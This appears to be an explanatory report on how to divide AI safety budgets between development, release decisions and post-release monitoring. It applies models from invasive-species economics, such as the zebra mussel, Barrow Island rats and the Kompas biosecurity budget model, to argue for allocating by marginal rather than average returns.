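# Dividing AI safety effort between development, release decisions and monitoring after release

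## What has to be divided, and why is the division hard?

AI safety is the work that companies, governments and researchers do to keep AI models from causing harm, whether through misuse or through behavior the developer never intended. Whoever funds this work has to decide which stages of a model's life to spend the money on. Suppose a developer can afford one more team of ten people. The team could work on training, so that the next model is less willing or less able to do harm. It could test finished models and advise on whether to release them. Or it could monitor the models that customers already use and stop any incidents it finds. A government agency with one grant to award faces the same choice. Since all three jobs are worth doing, showing that one of them is useful isn't enough to decide where the team should go.

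For more than two decades, economists who study invasive species have worked on a similar choice between keeping a pest out, looking for it early, and fighting it once it has spread. Most of the concepts in this section come from their work.

### The stages of the work

Upstream work happens while a developer designs and trains a model. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes several kinds. Developers remove harmful knowledge from the training data. They train the model on people's ratings of its answers. They also attack their own model and then train it to resist the attacks.

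The release gate consists of the tests, reviews and conditions by which a developer or regulator decides whether to release a model, to whom and with what limits. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company concluded its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own rules, which require stronger safeguards at that level. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) calls for developers to retrain the model to cause harm before publishing it, to see how bad the worst case is.

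Monitoring and response means watching models in use, detecting incidents, and stopping or repairing the harm. It includes marking AI-generated content so that investigators can trace it, spotting coordinated attacks by groups of AI agents, and sharing reports of serious incidents.

There is no agreement on these boundaries. Bengio and colleagues also have three stages, but their middle one covers safeguards built into a product, such as a filter on harmful answers, and leaves out the decision to release. Casper and Mindermann sort research into risk assessment, development, control after deployment, and the resilience of society. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) goes from research to internal deployment (the company's own use of a model), then to external deployment and incident response. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides the work by subject rather than stage, into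 security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Under the division used in this report, work on a single filter for dangerous answers falls into two stages, because the decision to require it belongs to the release gate, while running it and following up its alarms belongs to monitoring. A developer that tracks its spending by subject would therefore have to re-sort all of it to learn what it spends on each stage.

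The invasion economists' three stages are prevention, which lowers the chance that a pest arrives; surveillance, which means searching for it early; and control, which means removing or suppressing it once it is found. The papaya fruit fly calls for all three. According to *Budgeting and portfolio allocation for biosecurity measures* (Kompas, Chu and colleagues, 2019), the fly lives permanently in Papua New Guinea, next to Australia's Torres Strait islands, and crosses on the wind and on boats. Prevention consists of measures in the strait that keep flies from reaching the mainland, surveillance is a network of traps on the islands and the mainland, and control is mostly spraying. Even with prevention, officials detected the fly in the strait at least 373 times in ten years. At the spread rate the economists assumed, an infestation on one farm would reach 2,000 farms within a year.

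The two lists don't match one to one. Upstream work and the release gate both look like prevention, with the gate acting like a border inspection, while monitoring and response covers both surveillance and control. This pairing is an inference and appears in neither source.

### Where the next dollar should go

A planner needs a common measure to compare such different jobs. The usual one is expected loss, which multiplies the cost of each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results. A 2% yearly chance of a $500 million disaster is an expected loss of $10 million a year. Developers already consider both the severity and the probability of harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, estimates them for weapons-related misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control.

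L(u, g, m) is the expected loss that remains after spending u on upstream work, g on the release gate and m on monitoring and response. The planner wants to make L as small as possible while keeping u + g + m within the budget. Where to spend the next dollar depends on each measure's marginal return, which is how much L falls when that measure gets one more unit of money. The measure with the highest average return, total benefit divided by total spending, may not have the highest marginal return. Here are some invented numbers for a developer that has already spent $2 million on each measure.

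| Measure | Cut in expected loss from the first $1m | From the second $1m | Average so far | From a third $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream work | $10m | $8m | $9m | $5m |
| Release gate | $24m | $8m | $16m | $0.5m |
| Monitoring and response | $8m | $6m | $7m | $4m |

The release gate has by far the best record, at $16 million of avoided loss per million spent, but it is the worst place to spend the next million, which would save only $500,000 there. Perhaps the first testers caught the glaring dangers and a third group would mostly repeat their work. The next million is better spent on upstream work, where it would save $5 million. A developer that spent it on the gate instead might never notice the mistake, because the gate's average across $3 million of spending would still be about $10.8 million saved per million spent, higher than any other in the table.

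Kompas and colleagues blame misallocated pest budgets on the "winner takes all" principle, which means funding whatever has the highest average return. They propose allocating money in small blocks instead, with each block going to the measure where it does the most good. In their model of four Australian pests, the first million dollars cut expected losses by about $16.5 million and the second by about $10 million, so the average return depends heavily on how much is spent.

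*Economics of invasive species policy and management* (Epanchin-Niell 2017), a review of the field, recommends ranking by averages for discrete projects that don't affect one another, where the only question is which to fund. But managers are usually deciding how much to give each activity. The block method also has a weakness, because it relies on returns that shrink as spending grows. If an incident team is useless until it has enough people to cover nights and weekends, the first block of spending achieves nothing and the fifth achieves a lot, so managers have to compare whole teams instead.

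When several measures each get some money and returns diminish smoothly, the best division gives them all the same marginal return. Otherwise, moving a dollar from a measure with a lower return to one with a higher return would help. But the best division may also leave a measure with nothing, which economists call a corner solution. If the budget in the table were only $2 million, one million should go to the release gate and one to upstream work. Monitoring would get nothing, even though its first million would save $8 million, because the other two uses save more. A measure may therefore get nothing because the budget is still too small, or because the measure isn't worth funding at all. The University of Maryland paper *On Prevention and Control of an Uncertain Biological Invasion* examines when the best policy is a corner solution that relies on prevention alone or on control alone.

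### Damage that waits and damage that doesn't

Whether early detection is worth buying depends on what kind of damage it can still avert. Fixed loss is the part that occurs however quickly someone detects the problem. Growing loss is the part that increases until someone stops it. Kompas and colleagues build both into their model. Leaving out the discounting of future costs, the damage from one arrival comes to

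F + d · x₀ · (e^(rT) − 1) / r

where F is the fixed loss, x₀ the size of the problem on arrival, r its growth rate, d the damage that each unit does per year, and T the time in years until someone finds and removes it. Surveillance shortens T and does nothing about F.

The growing part can be extremely sensitive to T. If a problem doubles every week, stopping it after four weeks instead of eight cuts the growing loss by a factor of 17. By contrast, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, a livestock infection, causes a large fixed loss because other countries stop buying Australian animal products. In the model, the fixed part of that trade loss is about $5.7 billion, and faster detection would not reduce it. AI incidents plausibly come in both kinds, though this is again an inference. A fraud campaign run through a chatbot does more damage every day it continues, while an agent that publishes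 a hospital's patient records has done most of the harm by the time anyone could react.

### Each stage changes what the others are worth

The rows of the table depend on each other, although the table treats them as independent. Suppose a developer expects ten incidents a year at $2 million each, an expected loss of $20 million. An upstream programme that prevents eight of the ten would save $16 million, and a monitoring programme that halves the cost of each incident would save $10 million. Together they would save $18 million rather than $26 million, because monitoring would reduce the cost of only the two remaining incidents. Once the upstream programme is running, adding monitoring saves $2 million instead of $10 million. Similarly, if monitoring is already in place, adding the upstream programme saves $8 million instead of $16 million.

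In the studies of invasive species that Epanchin-Niell reviews, the best level of prevention rises when control after an invasion becomes more expensive or less effective. Prevention is therefore worth less when response is inexpensive and reliable. For AI, we should expect this only when the loss grows over time, because a fast response to a fixed loss saves nothing and leaves prevention worth as much as before.

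Some stages make each other more valuable. Epanchin-Niell points out that finding a pest early through surveillance is worth little if nobody can do much to control it afterwards. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) note that spending on quarantine and surveillance affects both the cost of eradication campaigns and how often they succeed. In AI, developers also learn from incidents what to look for. OpenAI lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. A monitoring team may therefore improve the next release decision as well as contain today's harm, so counting only the incidents it stops would understate its value.

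All this makes the calculation much harder. Most of the economic models in Epanchin-Niell's review optimise one stage and hold spending on the others fixed or tie it to a set rule, because treating several together is computationally difficult. But valuing prevention requires an assumption about what happens when it fails. A training team that argues for its own budget is therefore assuming, perhaps without realising it, something about how good the incident team is.

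### A budget of what, and how large?

Dividing a budget and setting its size are separate problems, so a well-divided budget can still be far too small. The planner divides a fixed budget by comparing measures with one another, but sets its size by adding money until another dollar, spent on the best remaining measure, would avert less than a dollar of expected loss. By that standard, the developer in the table should find more money, because the third million dollars spent on upstream work would avert $5 million of expected loss and the third million spent on monitoring would avert $4 million. It should still not spend a third million on the release gate, however large its budget.

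Money may not be the scarce resource either. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer limited by compute, the processing capacity it uses to train and run models. In the reference case, half of it goes to making models more capable, 45% to serving customers and 5% to safety research. Extra compute for safety has to come from customers, who lose services, or from capability research, which delays new models. Gan's model shows why a budget in dollars can mislead, but it treats safety research as a single block and so doesn't address how to divide it between stages. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI's safety monitoring requires 20% more compute during development and is also expected to lengthen waits for new products.

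The supply of skilled people is another limit, and money raises it slowly. Maui Now's *New Biosecurity Academy is training the next frontline inspectors* (2026) describes a Hawaiian programme that takes up to 20 students from November to March. Even a large grant would not put those inspectors to work before spring. Timing also matters because safety knowledge gained early protects every later model, while research that finishes after a release comes too late to inform that release decision.

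These limits can reverse a ranking of safety measures. Experiments on training methods may use a lot of compute and few people, while incident response may need the opposite. If compute is the limit, measures should be compared by the loss they avert per unit of compute, and one that looks expensive in dollars may rank higher.

### Why look to invasive species?

Invasion economics may offer answers because its problem has several difficult features that AI risk seems to share. Arrivals can be rare. Kompas and colleagues assume that foot-and-mouth disease would enter Australia about once in 50 years without extra prevention, so a surveillance programme costs money every year for an event that may be decades away. Invaders can also multiply once they arrive, and detection is imperfect even where people are looking. In July 2026, Big Island Now's *Dead coconut rhinoceros beetle found at Hilo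 International Airport* reported an invasive beetle in an airport trap. The beetle had probably entered after the previous check on June 16, so even a pest that the trap caught could have gone unnoticed for weeks. Red fire ants may have spent ten years in Queensland before anyone found them in 2001.

Some damage is also impossible to undo. In *Prepare, Respond, and Recover*, Hester and Bland (2024) trace the North American campaign against the emerald ash borer, a beetle that kills ash trees. As the beetle spread too far for each plan, managers moved from eradication to containment, then to suppressing outlying populations beyond the containment zone, and finally to reducing its impact with natural enemies. Casper and Mindermann similarly say that once a developer releases an open-weight model, the risks spread across borders and nobody can reverse the release.

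## Is preventing an invasion cheaper than fighting it?

Prevention costs money every year, including the many years in which no pest would have arrived anyway, though it looks like an obvious bargain once a pest such as the ash borer has spread too far to eradicate. To compare prevention with control, a planner needs to know how much prevention lowers the chance of an invasion, and how much worse off people would be after an invasion even if they responded well.

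### What a clean lake is worth

The zebra mussel is a small Eurasian shellfish that clogs the water pipes of North American power plants. Leung, Lodge and colleagues (2002), in *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure*, built a model of a lake that such a pest may invade. In each period it invades with probability I, and prevention effort E lowers that probability to

I · e^(−kE)

where k is the effectiveness of the effort. Each unit of effort removes the same share of whatever risk remains. If the first unit takes the risk from 8% to 4%, the second takes it to 2% and the third to 1%, so equal spending buys less and less.

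Once the pest is in the lake, its population N follows logistic growth. It multiplies almost exponentially at first and then slows as it nears K, the largest population the lake can support:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Leung and colleagues add random variation to this. Control kills a fraction of the population, and the survivors breed again.

The best decision today depends on what the manager will do later, which makes the problem hard to solve forwards. Stochastic dynamic programming instead starts at the last period and works backwards. In that period the manager has no later periods to consider, so it is easy to find the best action for each state of the lake, such as clean or lightly infested. The manager then moves back one period and chooses again, weighting each state the lake might be in next by its probability. Repeating this back to the first period gives a rule for what to spend in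 every state at every date.

It also gives two totals: W₀, the expected welfare (benefits minus costs) from now until the end of the plan if the lake starts clean, and W₁, the same total if mussels have just invaded. Prevention is worth buying when

cost of prevention < (absolute fall in invasion probability) × (W₀ − W₁)

Both totals assume that the manager makes the best decisions from then on. Cheap and effective control therefore raises W₁ and narrows the gap.

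For the zebra mussel, Leung and colleagues used seven years of records from 95 Michigan lakes. At the end, 56% were still free of mussels. If the risk was constant, it was −ln(0.56)/84, or about 0.7% a month. They calculated that for a lake with a power plant, society should be willing to pay up to $27,000 a month to cut this risk by 10%. That cut is only 0.07 percentage points, so the implied welfare gap between a lake without mussels and one with them is $27,000 / 0.0007, or about $38.6 million. Much of the gap comes from recurring costs. One treatment of the pipes costs $1.6 million and kills 95% of the mussels, and the best plan for the modelled plant was to repeat it every September.

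The $27,000 is the most it would be worth paying for a 10% cut. Leung and colleagues had no data on what any prevention programme costs or achieves, so they could not show that this sum would buy such a cut. They thought a full-time inspection station would cost less than the $324,000 a year their figure implies, which is plausible, but nobody knew whether a station would stop a tenth of invasions. They also pointed out that the US Fish and Wildlife Service gave the states $825,000 in 2001 to deal with aquatic invaders of all kinds in all lakes, and concluded that prevention was underfunded. But their figure is for a single lake with a power plant, and a lake without one would justify much less spending by this measure. On the other hand, the calculation counts only damage to industry and leaves out the native mussels that the invader is wiping out.

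A 10% cut in risk also mostly delays invasion. At a risk of 0.7% a month, mussels would reach about 57% of lakes within ten years, compared with 53% after the cut. Starting clean is worth far less when invasion is nearly inevitable. Leung and colleagues also simulated a risk of 20% a month, at which a lake would stay clean for only five months on average.

The formula for invasion probability helps show where spending on prevention should stop. If each extra $10,000 a month removes about 10% of the remaining risk (an invented figure) and the gap stays at $38.6 million, the first $10,000 avoids about $26,000 of expected loss. Once the manager is spending $100,000 a month, the monthly risk falls to about 0.26%, and another $10,000 would avoid slightly less than $10,000 of loss. The manager should stop there, although the lake still faces roughly a 3% chance of invasion each year. In a hypothetical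 example, Leung and colleagues also found that the best level of risk was never zero, because removing the last of it cost more than it saved.

### When only one measure is worth using

A manager who can use both prevention and control can compare them one pest at a time. In *International Trade and the Economics of Invasive Species Prevention and Control*, Olson and Roy do this for pests that arrive with imported goods. They first find the cheapest mix of the two that limits the invasion to a given size. They then choose that size by weighing the cost of achieving it against the damage, including the future damage from each pest's descendants.

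In an invented example, twelve infested crates arrive each year, and the manager wants no infestation to survive. Stopping the first crate costs $1,000, the second $2,000, and so on up to $12,000 for the last, because the remaining crates are harder to find. If cleaning up after a crate costs $6,500, the manager should stop six crates and clean up after the other six. If it costs $15,000, the manager should stop all twelve. If it costs $800, the manager should stop none and clean up after all of them. These last two cases are corner solutions, which the same two economists study in *On Prevention and Control of an Uncertain Biological Invasion*. The manager could also live with some of the damage when both measures cost more than they save.

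An existing invasion can raise or lower the best amount of prevention, as Olson (2006) explains in *The Economics of Terrestrial Invasive Species*. If the cost of removing one more pest depends mainly on how many the manager is already removing, a large invasion uses up the cheapest removals. Each new arrival is then expensive to remove, so prevention should rise. If the cost depends mainly on how common the pest is, a large invasion makes each pest easier to find and cheaper to remove, so prevention should fall.

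Olson cites evidence from past eradication campaigns that removing the last 1–10% of an invasion can cost as much as removing the first 90–99%. A manager who stops at 95% saves a lot of money but has to keep paying for control, because the remaining pests will breed. This is a good reason to spend more on prevention than the early costs of control would suggest.

In *Prevention or Control*, Kim, Lubowski and colleagues (2006) examine how to divide spending before and after a pest is discovered. They separate a pest's arrival from its discovery because nobody can control a pest they don't know about. The soybean aphid, for instance, was already established across the Corn Belt when officials confirmed it in the United States in 2000. In their model, the government can spend only on exclusion before discovery, such as border inspections and trade restrictions. After discovery, it can also spend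 on control, and it can continue exclusion to keep out further arrivals of the same pest.

They find that the larger share of spending should come before the first discovery, up to a threshold. Delaying discovery avoids damage and postpones spending on control and further exclusion. If the marginal cost of prevention is prohibitively high, however, the government should wait for the pest and then spend only on control. After discovery, the share of money spent on exclusion should grow as the pest population rises, until the population passes a second threshold and all spending should go to control.

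The first result conflicts with how governments tend to spend. Kim and colleagues report that the US Department of Agriculture's emergency programmes against new outbreaks cost an average of $10.4 million a year in 1991–95 and $298 million a year in 2002–04. But their model is purely theoretical, so it can't show how much of that money should have gone to the border. The second result is weaker, because it assumes that exclusion gets cheaper as the pest becomes common, and the model's structure rules out exclusion above the threshold. Kim and colleagues also fix the delay between arrival and discovery, so nobody in the model can pay to find a pest sooner. Models that include surveillance as a third measure remove that restriction.

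### How far ahead the planner looks

The case for prevention weakens quickly when the planner ignores the distant future. Leung and colleagues compared a 25-year plan with a 5-year one, which they describe as a politically driven time-frame, for the same hypothetical lake and pest. Over 25 years, prevention was a good investment. Even with the best possible control, a lake that started out invaded yielded only half the welfare of one where the manager began with the best prevention. Over five years, the best plan for a clean lake was to spend nothing on prevention or control, because most of the damage came later.

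The acceptable risk of invasion also rises near the end of any plan with a fixed end date. This happened in every scenario, because damage after that date didn't count. A manager who expects to change jobs in two years has similar incentives, even if the organisation's official plan runs for 25 years.

Economists usually discount future damage, counting a future dollar as worth less than a present one. At 3% a year, a dollar of damage fifty years from now counts as 23 cents today, and at 5% it counts as 9 cents. The value of keeping a pest out therefore depends on when it would have done its damage as well as how much. Epanchin-Niell and Liebhold (2015), in *Benefits of invasion prevention*, find that, other things equal, prevention is worth most against species that start to spread soon after arrival, spread fast, and do their damage in a large burst rather than a small yearly amount.

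They also estimated the total damage from three forest insects in the eastern United States. Epanchin-Niell summarises the results in *Examining the Benefits of Invasive Species Prevention*, published in Resources.

| Insect | Timing of the invasion | Estimated long-term damage |
|---|---|---|
| Emerald ash borer | Reaches all suitable forest about 50 years after introduction | About $15 billion |
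| Gypsy moth | Starts after 11 years, then spreads over several centuries | About $250 million |
| Hemlock woolly adelgid | Barely spreads for 60 years, then fills its range within 100 | Under $4 million |

The adelgid shows how much a delay matters. Counted from the date when people first noticed its damage, the loss is $21 million, about six times as much. A 3% discount rate over sixty years would produce almost exactly that factor. So a study that starts counting when the damage becomes visible will overstate the value of keeping out a species whose damage appears late. The comparison between species is rougher. Epanchin-Niell calls the estimates "back of the envelope", and each covers only one kind of damage, either the cost of removing trees (for the ash borer) or lost property value (for the other two).

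### Why cautious managers may prevent less

Finnoff, Shogren and colleagues (2007) found in *Take a risk* that more risk-averse managers chose less prevention and more control, although prevention might seem the cautious choice. They returned to the zebra mussel lake and compared managers who differed only in their attitude to risk. A risk-neutral manager judges a plan by its average result, while a risk-averse manager will accept a worse average in exchange for more certainty. At a 3% discount rate, weak risk aversion left the average yearly probability of invasion unchanged, moderate risk aversion raised it by 40%, and high risk aversion by 115%.

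This happens because spending on control is less risky. Control kills mussels that are definitely there, while prevention may achieve nothing, because the mussels might never have come or might come anyway, leaving the manager with both the cost of prevention and the damage. Choices (2006), a magazine on agricultural economics, adds that prevention can't always distinguish harmful arrivals from harmless ones, so some of the money is spent on species that would never have caused trouble.

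Risk aversion doesn't always reduce prevention. Imagine a manager with $100 million at stake, a 10% chance of losing $60 million of it, and no means of control. Paying $3 million to halve that chance would leave the average result unchanged, but a moderately risk-averse manager would still pay to make the disaster less likely. In the lake, risk aversion works against prevention because dependable control is available instead. Finnoff and colleagues acknowledge that theory alone doesn't settle whether risk aversion raises or lowers prevention, so they ran simulations. They varied six of the model's inputs, including the cost and effectiveness of each measure, from 10% to 350% of their starting values. On average over each range, the highly risk-averse manager still bought less prevention. The difference shrank when the pest grew faster, because the damage from an invasion was then more certain.

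In one of those tests, when control barely worked, managers of both kinds spent heavily on it and nothing on prevention, because clearing the mussels that had got in used up all the money. This complicates the usual view that poor control makes prevention more valuable. An organisation can get stuck in the same way, spending so much on current problems that it has no money left to prevent the next ones.

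Finnoff and colleagues also found that society did best under risk-neutral managers. This is nearly true by definition, since they measure welfare as an average and only the risk-neutral manager tries to maximise the average. The more useful finding is that cautious managers neglect prevention. Something similar may happen at an AI developer, though this is an inference. An executive who wants visible results may favour monitoring even where earlier safety work has the higher expected return, because a monitoring team can count the attacks it stopped but a training team can't count the incidents it prevented.

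### Does prevention return 100 times its cost?

Pest agencies often argue for prevention with the invasion curve, a chart of the area a pest occupies over time. The best-known version includes a claimed return on each dollar spent: $100 for prevention, $25 for eradication, $5 to $10 for containment, and $1 to $5 for protecting valuable sites from a widespread pest.

These numbers seem to originate in the Victorian Government's *Invasive Plants and Animals Policy Framework* (2010), an Australian document that prints them on the chart without a reference. The surrounding text cites research, including an economic model of weeds in the grain industry, but only to support the general point that acting early pays. The document is also inconsistent about the size of the advantage. The text describes eradication as sometimes almost as cost-effective as prevention, while the chart shows prevention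 as four times as cost-effective.

Other organisations then repeated the chart without adding evidence for its numbers. CSIRO Publishing printed the curve and its returns in a book and credited the Victorian government. The *Eastern Region Pest Animal Strategy 2020–2030* reprints the ratios and labels them "indicative only". In Canada, the Invasive Species Centre's *Invasive species and stages of management* uses the Victorian curve and describes prevention as the most cost-effective solution.

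The ranking also has a large exception, which the Victorian Government itself points out. Biological control, which means releasing a natural enemy of the pest, usually begins after the pest is widespread, when returns are supposed to be lowest. Yet the policy document cites an estimate that Australia's programmes against weeds have returned about $23 per dollar since 1903. For South Africa, Olson cites estimates ranging from 8 to 1 for a weed called red sesbania to 709 to 1 for jointed cactus. Such figures also need caution, because some cover only successful programmes. Another set of studies in Olson's review, with returns between 1.9 and 24 for land pests, leaves out failures like the cane toad, which Australia introduced in 1935 to eat beetles and which became a pest itself.

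In a 2022 global study, which SciDev.Net reported under the headline *Invasive species prevention could save trillions*, researchers found that $73 billion had gone on control or eradication once damage was already under way, and only a fraction of management spending on prevention. They also modelled the extra cost of delay. But prevention's small share of spending doesn't show that it has a high return. Much of the world's control money goes on pests that arrived long ago, which no new border measure can keep out. The share also varies a lot between countries and methods of counting. Olson, citing a 2001 government report, puts prevention at about half of US federal spending on invasive species.

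Even a carefully measured ratio of 100 to 1 would be an average, so it would be a poor guide to what the next dollar would return. In the lake example above, the first $100,000 a month returned about $1.70 per dollar, but one more dollar would have returned slightly less than a dollar. The returns on the chart are also far too general, since the damage that prevention would have avoided differs by a factor of more than 3,700 among the three forest insects alone.

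A bigger problem comes from studying only species that did invade. Leung and colleagues note that only a small proportion of transported species survive every step from the journey to causing harm. Suppose that 100 foreign species could arrive, that keeping out each one costs $1 million, and that only one would do any damage, costing $100 million. Someone who later studied only that species would calculate that $1 million of prevention would have saved $100 million. But nobody knew in advance which species it would be, so preventing the damage would have meant keeping out all 100 for $100 million, a return of 1 to 1. This suggests that it is easy to make the same error with AI by dividing the cost of a famous incident by the price of the one test that would have caught it. That calculation leaves out the many other tests that the developer would have had to run and that would have found nothing.

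Evaluating a whole route of entry, harmless arrivals included, avoids this error. The Ecological Society of America's *Slowing the insect invasion* (2014) reports such a study of the international rules that require exporters to heat or fumigate wooden pallets and crates. The study found a net benefit of $11.7 billion, despite critics' arguments that prevention only delays invasions and that many introduced insects do little damage. The rules produce a net benefit because the damage from widening infestations adds up over time. This is much better evidence for prevention than the invasion curve, because it compares the cost of treating shipments with the damage from all the insects that arrive this way. It supports having the rules, but a government deciding whether to make them stricter would need to know how many more insects the extra treatment would stop and what it would cost.

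## When is early detection the better buy?

Border measures never stop every pest, and in the models of prevention and control described so far, the planner mostly waits for somebody to notice the pests that get through. The planner could also pay people to look for them, but this is worthwhile only if a pest is much cheaper to deal with when found early.

### Why one measure often beats two

In *Preventing pest invasion on islands* (2009) and *Protecting islands from pest invasion* (2010), Moore, Rout and colleagues looked for the cheapest way to protect a pest-free island. The island's manager can spend on quarantine, which is a form of prevention, on surveillance, or on both. They found that the best plan rarely includes both.

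An invented example shows why. Rats reach an island in 4% of years, and if nobody is looking for them, they spread everywhere and cost $50 million. Quarantine and surveillance each cost $600,000 a year. Quarantine halves the chance of an arrival, while surveillance always finds the rats early. The table gives the average yearly cost of each plan, including the measures themselves, under two assumptions about the cost of an arrival that is detected early.

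| Plan | Early-detected arrival costs $5m | Early-detected arrival costs $40m |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Quarantine only | $1.6m | $1.6m |
| Surveillance only | $0.8m | $2.2m |
| Both | $1.3m | $2.0m |

Surveillance is much cheaper overall than quarantine when an early-detected arrival costs $5 million, but quarantine is cheaper when it costs $40 million. Buying both is never the cheapest plan here, whatever an early-detected arrival costs, because each measure reduces what the other can save, as with the upstream and monitoring programmes in the earlier example. If each measure cost only $300,000, buying both would be cheapest when an early-detected arrival costs between $15 million and $35 million. A combination therefore makes sense when both measures are cheap compared with the damage and neither would prevent all of it alone.

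The columns match the conditions that Moore and colleagues give. Surveillance is best when it is considerably more cost-effective than quarantine and early detection saves a lot, as it does when damage grows with the number of pests. Quarantine is best when it is the more effective measure, or when even a small incursion costs nearly as much as a full invasion. Quarantine also becomes a better choice as eradication becomes less reliable. If finding the rats early costs $5 million but eradication then works only 30% of the time, each arrival costs an average of $5 million + 0.7 × $50 million = $40 million, which puts the manager in the right-hand column.

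### The rats of Barrow Island

Barrow Island, a nature reserve of 235 square kilometres off north-western Australia, has mammals that have died out or become threatened on the mainland. It also has a very large gas plant, which the government allowed on condition that no foreign species became established. When Moore and colleagues applied their model to black rats there, surveillance was the best strategy, but the managers were investing heavily in quarantine. They suggested this was because managers tend to be risk-averse and because management, environmental and social costs are hard to add up. In the zebra mussel lake, however, risk aversion pushed managers away from prevention.

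Greenslade, Burbidge and colleagues argued for keeping both measures in *Keeping Australia's islands free of introduced rodents* (2013). They pointed out that people had so far eradicated rats only from relatively small islands, mostly ones with no native mammals that the campaign might also harm, and from larger islands only where there were no such mammals. Barrow has many native mammals. Their argument is about which column of the table applies. If early detection doesn't reliably lead to eradication, Moore and colleagues' own conditions favour quarantine.

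There is some evidence on the other side. *Zero-tolerance biosecurity protects high-conservation-value island nature reserve* (Scott, McKirdy and colleagues, 2017) mentions that black rats had reached Barrow Island before the gas project and that people eradicated them. This shows that rats can be removed there, but it is weak evidence that they could be removed after spreading across the whole island.

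In their published response to Greenslade's group, Moore and colleagues said they had never recommended a strategy for Barrow. They had used the rat data to illustrate a method, and decision models "do not make decisions". That is fair, but a manager using the method would still have to settle the question about eradication, because the method's result depends on it.

Greenslade and colleagues also report that, in models of the island, if rats became widespread (an estimated 4% risk), it might be more cost-effective not to attempt eradication. This happens when removing the rats would cost more than the future damage it averts. Suppose that clearing the island would cost $80 million and that the rats would do $50 million of damage if left alone. The manager should then leave them and count the loss from failing to detect them as $50 million. But much of that $50 million would represent animals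 that live nowhere else, and somebody has to choose their price. If they are priced at $100 million, eradication becomes worthwhile, and so does spending more on finding rats early or keeping them out. Greenslade and colleagues accept such models as useful guidance for islands where less could be lost.

Barrow's managers used both measures on a large scale. Scott and colleagues report that from 2009 to 2015, 12.2 million tonnes of freight went to the island, and inspectors spent nearly 1.5 million hours checking it. Searches on the island took more than 140,000 person-hours a year. No foreign species is known to have established itself, and black rats never arrived, although they were common at the ports and supply bases. This is a good record, but it can't settle the dispute because nobody tested surveillance alone under the same conditions.

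Inspectors found foreign organisms 1,411 times at the border and another 141 times were recorded on the island. Border finds were a poor guide to which animals would turn up later, so a manager could not have used them to decide what to search for. Ordinary workers, all trained in biosecurity, made 59% of the finds on the island, and scientific surveys made 29%. The workers covered only the project's own land, where most cargo and people arrived, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the scientists. Even so, training people who are already in the right place looks like a cheap form of surveillance.

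A newer study, *Cost-effective portfolio allocation across quarantine, surveillance and eradication using info-gap theory* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to the managers' view. It considers a planner whose estimates may be badly wrong. Info-gap theory looks for the plan that can tolerate the largest errors before its cost becomes unacceptable, not the plan that is cheapest if the estimates are right. By that standard, combining quarantine and surveillance is more robust, with more of the money going to quarantine where it is more cost-effective. This doesn't contradict Moore and colleagues, because a planner should often buy only one measure if they trust the estimates, but may reasonably pay extra for a second as insurance if they don't.

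### From an arrival to a budget

Kompas and colleagues built a model to choose prevention and surveillance together for several pests. Every step of the model requires someone to estimate a number.

The model starts with how often the pest arrives. Without extra prevention, arrivals are a years apart on average. Spending q a year on prevention lengthens the gap to

U = a + bq

where b is the number of years that each unit of spending adds. Once the pest is in the country, it grows exponentially from its arrival size x₀ at rate r.

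Next comes detection. Every pest has a natural detection point M, the size at which farmers or passers-by would certainly notice it without any active search. Spending s a year on surveillance lowers the detection point to

x₀ + (M − x₀) · e^(−hs)

where h is the effectiveness of the search. Each extra dollar removes the same share of what is left between the detection point and the arrival size, so returns diminish, as they do for prevention in the lake. Somebody may also find the pest before it reaches this point. For a pest that starts out small, the model makes discovery about equally likely at any size up to the detection point.

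Discovery sets the cost of the arrival. Eradication costs a fixed amount per infested unit, so a pest that is ten times larger costs ten times as much to remove. The fixed loss and the growing loss come on top. If all this adds up to L per arrival and the discount rate is i, the yearly equivalent of all future arrivals is approximately

i · L / (e^(iU) − 1)

The planner chooses q and s to minimise this amount plus the spending itself. Kompas and colleagues first do this for each pest as if money were unlimited. If the total spending exceeds the budget, they cut $1,000 wherever the cut would do the least harm, and repeat until the plan fits.

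The table shows the best yearly budget for each pest in 2012 dollars. The last column shows what each budget would be if the total could not exceed $10 million.

| Pest | Prevention | Surveillance | Expected eradication cost | Prevention and surveillance under a $10m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-and-mouth disease | $15.1m | 0 | $0.3m | $1.2m |
| Red fire ants | 0 | $8.3m | $4.3m | $5.3m |
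| Papaya fruit fly | $0.75m | $1.85m | $0.5m | $2.3m |
| Orange hawkweed | 0 | $1.5m | $0.4m | $1.2m |

The best plan costs $27.4 million a year for prevention and surveillance combined. Kompas and colleagues advise setting aside another $5.5 million a year for any eradications needed.

### Why the four pests get such different budgets

Foot-and-mouth disease gets no surveillance money because nearly all the damage is a fixed trade loss of $5.7 billion, so surveillance can save very little. The virus is also undetectable for the first 14 days, and farmers would notice sick animals by day 23 anyway, so surveillance could bring detection forward by nine days at most. The only active search in the model is testing milk from dairy herds, and spending $1.25 million a year on it would bring detection forward by four days. By the model's figures, even a programme that found every outbreak on day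 14 would save less than $40 million per outbreak. With outbreaks about 65 years apart, that is worth under $200,000 a year.

Prevention makes the whole $5.7 billion loss less frequent. Each $1 million a year adds one year to the average gap between outbreaks, so $15.1 million stretches it from 50 years to about 65. By the formula above, this cuts the yearly equivalent of the trade loss from about $49 million to $28 million. It saves $1.40 for each dollar spent, which matches the ratio Kompas and colleagues report. That return is modest, and it falls from about $1.9 million for the first million spent to about $1 million for the fifteenth. This programme therefore loses more than nine-tenths of its funding when the total budget shrinks to $10 million, although it is by far the largest when money is plentiful.

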